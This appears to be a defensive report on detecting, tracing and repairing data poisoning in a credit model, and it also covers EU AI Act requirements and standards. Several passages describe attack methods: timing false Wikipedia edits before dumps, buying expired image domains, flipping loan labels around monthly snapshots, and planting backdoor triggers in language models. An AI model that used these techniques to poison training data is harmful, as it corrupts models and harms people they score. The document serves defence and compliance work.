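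Maintainers also have to calculate the hashes before an attacker can replace the images. The COYO-700M collection took nearly a year to assemble, and on its release day 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000. A maintainer who waited until then to calculate hashes could have recorded an attacker's image as the original. The NSA and its partners also ask maintainers to download their own collections periodically and to remove or review anything that has changed.

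Hashes don't help if false content gets into the original copy, because everyone who downloads that copy receives the same false text with a valid hash. English Wikipedia produces its copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. About 32% of the corrections they studied took editors more than an hour, so a well-timed false edit could often survive until the article was copied.

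The researchers propose copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict the time. If editors take an average time Δ to correct a false edit and the copying takes a time T, the share of articles protected is about

1 − Δ / T.

If a correction takes 2.5 hours and the copying takes 24 hours, this comes to 89.5%. They also suggest holding each copy back and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. A one-day delay would let editors catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

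Both measures depend on someone noticing the edit. An attacker could repeat the edit from new accounts or choose articles that few people read. Smaller Wikipedia editions may need more protection, since 22 of the 35 other languages in the study were easier to poison than English. A developer can also create a delay without Wikipedia's help by comparing one copy with the next and dropping passages that editors removed in between.

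The lender has the same weakness. If it copies the branch's outcomes on the first of every month, an employee can change 500 labels the evening before and change them back the next day. An auditor who later compares the branch's live records with the payment ledger will find nothing wrong, so reviewers should always check the training copy instead. The lender should also copy the data at unannounced times, hold recent changes back for a week or more, and investigate any change that someone soon reverses.

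Data from general web crawling is harder to protect, because there is no original version to hash and no editor whose corrections one could wait for. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Agreement between sites is good evidence only if different people control them. If an organisation can't check such data properly, the agencies advise it not to use the data until there is some way to establish trust in it.

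### The guidance on anomaly detection

The same sheet recommends running anomaly detection before training to find and remove poisoned records by their unusual patterns. In the earlier calculation with Isolation Forest, only about five of the 10,000 flagged records were poisoned. If the lender removed all 10,000 automatically, it would lose about 9,995 clean records, many of them from unusual borrowers about whom the model already has little data.

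In the sheet, the agencies are more cautious about large general-purpose models, for which they consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact filtering methods. The same caution suits the lender, which can follow the advice by sending flagged records to a reviewer but shouldn't treat a run with no flags as evidence of clean data.

### From one false label to 500

Suppose a reviewer checks the self-employed electrician's loan against the payment ledger and finds that its "repaid" label is false. The official guidance offers little help on what to do next. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to stop training and audit the whole database if it fails its certificate check before a training run. But the lender's database would pass, because the false change came through the branch's account in the normal way.

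The lender should preserve the evidence before anyone corrects the label. It needs read-only copies of the training data, the change log, the ledger page, the review entry and every model trained on this source, with a hash of each. The sheet also says organisations should not store suspicious data. That makes sense for the training database, but an organisation that deletes its only copy can no longer investigate. The lender should therefore move suspicious records to a sealed area that the training software can't read.

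Next, the lender should suspend the account that made the change, keep new deliveries from the branch in the holding area, and keep the branch's 20,000 existing records out of any new training run. Those records include all the data on self-employed borrowers in the region, so a model trained without them would make unreliable predictions about that group. The lender should therefore postpone retraining and have staff decide the group's applications in the meantime.

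The lender can then search for related records. It should first ask whether the payment system can export final balances, because a program could then compare all 20,000 outcomes in minutes. If the ledgers are on paper or in an old system, someone has to open them one at a time, and the change log helps decide which ones to open. The table uses invented numbers to show how such a search might go.

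| Loans to check against the ledger | Checks | False labels found | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's original find | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other outcomes the same account changed from "defaulted" to "repaid" | 460 | 429 | 430 |
| The same kind of change from a colleague's account on the same evenings | 85 | 60 | 490 |
| "Repaid" outcomes that either account entered directly for self-employed borrowers | 600 | 10 | 500 |

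The last ten never appeared as changes because the employee entered them falsely from the start. At five minutes each, all these checks take about 95 hours. Checking every "repaid" loan to a self-employed borrower at the branch would take 775 hours.

The log also helps distinguish tampering from carelessness. If staff enter 1% of outcomes wrongly, the branch will have accidentally recorded about 20 defaults as repaid. These errors should be spread across many accounts and dates, while the false labels in the table come from two accounts and a limited number of evenings. The lender should correct both kinds of error but count them separately.

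If the source is an outside supplier, the lender has no account names to search. It can still compare successive versions of the data and check every record whose label changed from default to repaid. This comparison would not reveal a label that was already false in the first delivery, so the lender would still need outside evidence such as bank statements.

The investigators don't know that there are 500 false labels, so they need another way to decide when to stop searching. Judging by earlier deliveries, a group of this size should contain about 1,200 defaults, but the training data has only 700. That leaves about 500 missing, though chance could move that figure by about 90 either way. The investigators can also check a random sample of 300 from the roughly 8,000 "repaid" loans in the group that nobody has checked. If careful ledger checks find no false labels in the sample, there are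 probably no more than about 80 left. That many would hardly change the model's decisions, although an investigator who wants to identify an accomplice might continue.

The lender should also raise the sampling rate at any source linked to the attack, such as another branch where the same employee worked. If a source has 20,000 loans and 100 of them have false labels, about 630 ledger checks with a sensitivity of 0.95 give a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. These checks take more than 50 hours per source, so the lender probably can't do them for all 40 sources.

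### Tracing poison in text, images and code

Text, images and code from the web rarely come with a log of who changed each record. Several research tools trace a bad output of the trained model back to the records that caused it.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that traces unsafe output from a code-completion model to the poisoned files in its training data. A language model summarises the unsafe logic in the output. A search program then selects the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks each one for the same logic. In most of the tests, 20 poisoned files were hidden among 80,000 clean ones. The tool missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and after the researchers removed the files it identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

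In one of those tests, the tool also flagged 40 clean files. The paper rounds this false alarm rate to zero, but about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. This is still a very good result for an investigator, who would only have to read 60 files. The tool cost about 33 cents per bad output and traced the poison accurately among eight million clean files.

Investigators should be careful about relying on published accuracy, as an older tool shows. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) report that their method found more than 96.8% of the poisoned records, and that more than 98.4% of the records it identified were poisoned. The method repeatedly clusters the training records and rules out those that appear innocent. When Gao and colleagues tried it on code, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poison. They argue that clustering fails because attackers design the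 poisoned code to look harmless.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports almost perfect tracing in fine-tuning data for language models. But 5% of the 5,000 records were poisoned, 100 times the lender's rate, so the result may not hold when poison is rare. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their records, so the organiser has no central dataset to search. For this setting, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to trace an attack to the participant responsible.

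An attacker could also misuse tracing by reporting a fake bad output to make clean records look poisoned. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly, and suggest that a person screen the reports. An organisation should confirm that the model produces the reported output before removing anyone's data.

A reviewer who has found a poisoned record can search the rest of the data for the same phrase, code or uploader without waiting for a bad output. For images, SAGE can run a similar search from two confirmed examples. None of these methods would find the lender's other false labels.

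### Correcting, deleting or rolling back

Deleting poisoned records leaves most of the damage in place when the attack falsified their labels. After the attack, the data contains 700 defaults among 10,000 self-employed borrowers. Deleting the 500 false records leaves 700 defaults among 9,500, a rate of 7.4%. The rate stays low because those 500 borrowers really did default, and deleting their records removes them from the count. Correcting the labels brings the rate back to 12%.

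Correction also works if the list is incomplete. Correcting only the first 430 labels would already bring the rate to 11.3%, above the 7% at which the lender approves. Deletion is better for invented loans and for documents written to plant a trigger, because they have no true version to restore.

Rollback, which means putting an earlier model back into use, takes much less time than an investigation but requires a model from before the attack. *Data Poisoning* recommends logging the version and hash of the data used in every training run, which makes such a model easy to identify. If the earliest false label on the list dates from March, the lender can go back to February's model. It should test that model first, because the list may not include the earliest poison. February's model also won't reflect anything the lender has learned since, including any real change in how often borrowers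 default.

The lender can combine these responses by rolling back on the day of the find, correcting the labels over the following weeks, and then training a new model from scratch. It can use the same log to identify which models were trained on the false labels. It should rescore the applicants those models approved, since some of the loans may not have been paid out yet.

### Whether clean training removes the effect

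Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to continue training the poisoned one on clean data. The NSA and its partners recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. They say this works only during training, not on a finished model.

Even during training, adding clean data works better against some attacks than others. If the lender added 10,000 clean records of loans to self-employed borrowers, with the same 12% default rate, the recorded rate for the group would rise from 7% to 9.5%. Clean data does much less against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in it, as Souly and colleagues showed in their experiments.

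There is less evidence on training with clean data after the poison, and that evidence doesn't support relying on it. In the experiments described earlier, clean training only slowly weakened a backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues, and it didn't remove the strongest backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues. A developer who can afford it should therefore return to a version of the model saved before it trained on the poison, or start again with corrected data.

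Whichever method the organisation uses, it has to confirm that the effect is gone. The lender can rerun its sentinel inputs for self-employed borrowers and check that their average predicted risk has returned to about 12%. It should train the corrected model more than once to distinguish a real recovery from normal variation between runs.

Ordinary tests can't confirm that a backdoor is gone, because a backdoored model answers normally without the trigger. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without a backdoor. A confirmed poisoned record allows a better test, because investigators can often read the trigger in it. They should try the trigger first on the old model, then on the repaired one. If it produces the planted behaviour only in the old model, the repair has probably worked. If it doesn't work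 on the old model either, a normal answer from the repaired one isn't evidence that the repair worked, and the investigators may have misidentified the trigger. The test covers only the triggers they have found, so the organisation should keep searching the data for others.

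## What the rules for high-risk systems require, and what counts as evidence

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, so lenders there will soon have legal as well as commercial reasons to look for poisoned records. The Act requires measures against data poisoning but leaves the choice to the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it into service under its own name. It does not require anyone to read a random sample of training records. The provider has to show that whatever measures it chooses, including sampling, are adequate.

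### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside conformity assessment.

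Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk category. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidance on recruitment, classification depends on how much the system actually influences the decision. The same reasoning would probably apply to a credit model whose scores loan officers nearly always follow.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were late. Legal 500's legal briefing *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and says they apply whether or not the standards are ready. The lender therefore can't count on more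 time if the standards are late again.

A credit model already in use on 2 December 2027 falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear whether retraining the same model on new data counts as such a change. A lender relying on this exemption would have to avoid major improvements to the model, and it would be no safer from poisoning, since an attacker can add false labels before any retraining. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

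### What Articles 10 and 15 require

The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, requires providers to manage where their data comes from and how they label, clean and update it. Training data must be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Act's explanatory notes extend this to the labels, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* shows. Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but a false "repaid" label is an error whoever entered it. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the provider will use the system, which is a good reason to check default rates by group.

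The European Commission's *Article 15* covers poisoning by name. Paragraph 5 requires measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data, but only "where appropriate". The provider first decides when they are appropriate, and a supervisor may later disagree. Because the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, a provider can't leave poisoning out if it is a realistic threat. A detection tool alone won't be enough, since the provider also needs a way to respond to what the tool finds and repair the damage.

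Paragraph 5 opens by referring to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that may not cover insiders. The attacker in the running example is a branch employee with permission to edit loan outcomes. A court could decide that falsifying records goes beyond that permission, or that an employee isn't a third party. In either case, the lender has the same duty under Article 10 to keep errors out of the data.

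Neither article sets a minimum probability of detecting poisoned data. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses how hard the requirements may be to implement, given recent machine-learning research. The explanatory note on cybersecurity, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, is no more specific; it gives "security controls" as an example of suitable measures.

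The lender could therefore comply without human sampling if its other measures were good enough. But statistical tests are weak for small groups, and false labels look plausible. If the lender could have checked its payment ledger but never did, it would struggle to argue that its data was free of errors "to the best extent possible".

A company that sells credit-scoring software may have another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting them if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. The company's duties under Article 10 remain, so it still has to deal with false labels.

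### The documents and who reads them

The provider must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives the authorities "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form". Annex IV of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the origin of the data, the labelling procedures, the cleaning methods, the test reports and the cybersecurity measures. Its only example of a cleaning method is outlier detection, which would have flagged about five of the lender's 500 false labels. A provider that relied on outlier detection could document its cleaning methods accurately and still have almost no protection against this attack.

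Smaller companies may use a simplified form. They may also scale their quality management to their size, but the European Parliament and Council still require it to be rigorous enough for compliance.

For most uses in Annex III, no outside assessor reads these documents before the system goes into use. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, currently have a role only for biometric systems, so the lender assesses its own credit model. A supervisor may ask for the documents later, which for financial services in Germany would be BaFin, according to Legal 500. No outsider may read the file, then, until something has gone wrong and the people who wrote it have left. To find gaps sooner, the lender can ask its internal auditors or an outside firm to review the file as an assessor would.

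### Standards and sector rules

Harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested, are meant to fill in the detail. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method has to prove compliance itself.

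The most relevant standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), covers cybersecurity and is still a draft. It has a clause on data poisoning, with separate parts on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Other clauses cover poisoning resistance tests, acceptance criteria and documentation. None of the headings mentions human review. Even if the final version requires it, the draft's introduction lets providers use other measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their documentation.

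The draft's definition of poisoning includes any manipulation of data that a model retrieves while answering, so the invented hot-dog ranking described earlier would probably qualify. The draft defines detection as based on monitoring, system behaviour, data characteristics or departures from expected operation. Comparing a loan with the payment ledger is the lender's most reliable check, but it doesn't fit easily into that list, so the final version should add comparison with outside evidence.

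Such a change may come late. The public enquiry ended on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. To save time, the European standards bodies have decided that AI standards may skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. If that happens here, the first version could go into use with known gaps.

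The standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, is further behind. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a project that began in September 2024 and will define measures of correctness, completeness and representativeness. In June 2025, the head of the working group outlined the standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025). The outline had clauses on poisoned data and poisoned annotations, but both referred readers to the cybersecurity standard. False labels could therefore be missed, because the dataset and security teams may each think the other is responsible for them. A third standard, on quality management, is complete, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as EN 18286:2026.

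Other texts mention data poisoning but do not bind the lender. ETSI, another European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a security baseline for AI under which developers record where their public training data came from. NIST's catalogue of attacks is a reference work, and its cybersecurity profile for AI appeared as a preliminary draft in December 2025. For medical devices, a January 2025 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider.

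In the EU, product makers also have to keep track of how the AI Act fits with their sector's law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where AI Act duties may be limited because a product law, such as the one on medical devices, already gives equal or better protection. Machinery now falls mainly under its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

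| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10, 11 and 15 | Binding law, applies from the dates above | Data errors, documentation, measures against poisoning |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft at the enquiry of May to July 2026 | Measures, tests and acceptance criteria for poisoning |
| prEN 18284, dataset quality | In preparation | Correctness of data, with planned clauses on poison |
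| EN 18286, quality management | Complete, voluntary | The provider's general procedures |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Baseline security, including data origins |
| NIST attack catalogue | Published, voluntary | Types of attack and defence |
| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft of December 2025, voluntary | Managing security risks of AI |
| US guidance on AI medical devices | Draft of January 2025, not binding | Poisoning as a threat to consider |
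| HITRUST requirement | Applies only to organisations seeking that certification | Checking training data for poison |

### The evidence file

There is no official measure of success, so the lender has to supply its own. A useful file lets an outsider recalculate every claim in it. The table shows what the lender could record for the running example.

| Item | What the lender records | How an assessor can test it |
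|---|---|---|
| Attack size | 500 false labels among 10,000 self-employed borrowers, and 50 for groups of 1,000 | Read the results of the retraining tests at those counts |
| Automated checks | How often each check raises an alarm for each kind of attack | Falsify labels in a copy and rerun the checks |
| Sampling plan | 1,200 ledger checks per round: 60 from each of ten named groups and 600 from the whole set | Repeat the random draw and compare the record numbers |
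| Reviewer sensitivity | 45 of 50 test records flagged, or 0.90 | Plant new test records |
| Change log | Who changed each outcome, who approved it and which ledger page they saw | Trace 20 changes back to the ledger |
| Incidents | Each confirmed false label, the search that followed and the models affected | Follow one case from discovery to correction |

The lender can measure how often its automated checks catch an attack by falsifying a known number of labels in a copy of one source's data, running the checks, and repeating this 100 times with different loans. By calculation, the test on the source's default rate, with the alarm set at 17, catches an attack of about 310 false labels nine times in ten. Real deliveries vary more than the calculation assumes, so the lender should repeat the exercise on several past deliveries and record the actual results. It should also record that the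 default-rate test misses the balanced attack, which changes equal numbers of labels in both directions.

The sampling plan needs two detection probabilities. At the measured sensitivity of 0.90, the plan has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500 false labels if the attacker's target is one of the ten named groups, and a 24% chance if it isn't. If the sensitivity is 0.79, the low end of the confidence interval, those chances fall to 93% and 21%.

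The file should include even a figure as low as 24%, because the 95% alone wouldn't show an assessor how much the plan depends on which groups the lender chose. With both figures, the assessor can ask how the lender chose the groups, who approved the list and when it last changed.

The lender should also fix the attack size, the groups and the number of records before it draws the sample, and store a hash of the plan with someone outside the team. Otherwise it could read the results and then choose an attack size that makes them look good.

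### Telling a real programme from a nominal one

Suppose another lender with the same data has only one sentence about poisoning in its file: "We manually reviewed 300 random training records and found no signs of poisoning." Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, a clean sample of that size is consistent with as many as 10,000 poisoned records in a million, 20 times as many as in the running example. Reviewers who didn't check the ledger would probably have missed a false "repaid" label.

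Such a review could meet the HITRUST requirement, which lists manual inspection as an option but sets no sample size or detection rate. An assessor who checks only whether the organisation inspected its data would have to conclude that it did.

Three hundred checks can be enough, depending on the attack. The lender could use them to compare 60 loans from each of five named groups with the ledger. At a sensitivity of 0.95, this would give it about a 95% chance of catching an attack that falsified 5% of the labels in any one group. An assessor should therefore ask which attack the review was meant to find and how likely it was to find it.

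The time reviewers spent is easy to check. At five minutes each, 300 ledger checks take 25 hours. If the review log shows 300 verdicts from one person in a single afternoon, that person didn't open the ledger for most of them.

A log can also be suspect because it records too few errors. Suppose again that staff enter 1% of outcomes wrongly by accident. Reviewers who do 1,200 ledger checks with a sensitivity of 0.95 should find about 11 of these errors, and the chance that they find none is roughly one in 100,000. A report of no errors of any kind is therefore much better evidence of careless reviewing than of perfect data, unless the lender can show that its staff almost never make mistakes.

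The assessor can test the reviewers by adding 20 false labels to the review copy without telling them. If their sensitivity is 0.90, they should flag about 18, and they would flag fewer than 15 only about 1% of the time. A result that low would justify rechecking the records they had approved.

Finally, the assessor should look at what happened after reviewers found false labels. A real programme has records of corrected labels, further ledger checks and decisions about whether to delay training. If nobody on the review team has the authority to stop a training run, the model may learn from the false labels while the team is still discussing them.

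### How detailed the duty should be

The Act doesn't include a sampling duty, such as a minimum number of records to check, and there are good reasons to leave one out. Checking 6,000 random records would take the lender 500 hours, and a developer with a web-scale corpus would learn almost nothing from a sample of that size.

Detailed rules also go out of date. A sampling rule written when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024 might well have assumed that attackers need to poison a certain share of the data, but experiments by Souly and colleagues a year later showed that a fixed number of documents can be enough. An attacker could also read the rule and keep the attack small enough to escape it. The European Parliament and Council already say that late standards have made compliance more burdensome than expected, and a detailed duty without a finished standard would probably add to that burden.

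On the other hand, vague duties favor lenders that make only token checks. If one lender spends 100 hours a round on ledger checks and another spends two and a half hours glancing at 300 records, both can write "manual review performed" in their documentation. With no outside assessment before launch, the difference may go unnoticed for years. The more thorough lender gets no credit for its extra work and has higher costs than its competitor.

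A better rule would leave the method open but require every provider to state the smallest attack it plans for, its chance of detecting that attack, and the evidence for both figures. This would add little to the work of preparing the evidence file, and the rule wouldn't go out of date when researchers discover a new attack or a better detector. It would fit naturally in the cybersecurity standard's acceptance criteria.

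Providers could still manipulate the figures. The lender that reviewed 300 random records could claim a 95% chance of detection by assuming an attack of 10,000 records and perfect reviewers. The rule would therefore have to base the assumed attack size on how many poisoned records are enough to cause harm. If a retraining test shows that 500 false labels can change who gets a loan, the provider would have to report its chance of detecting 500, which is at most 14% with 300 records.
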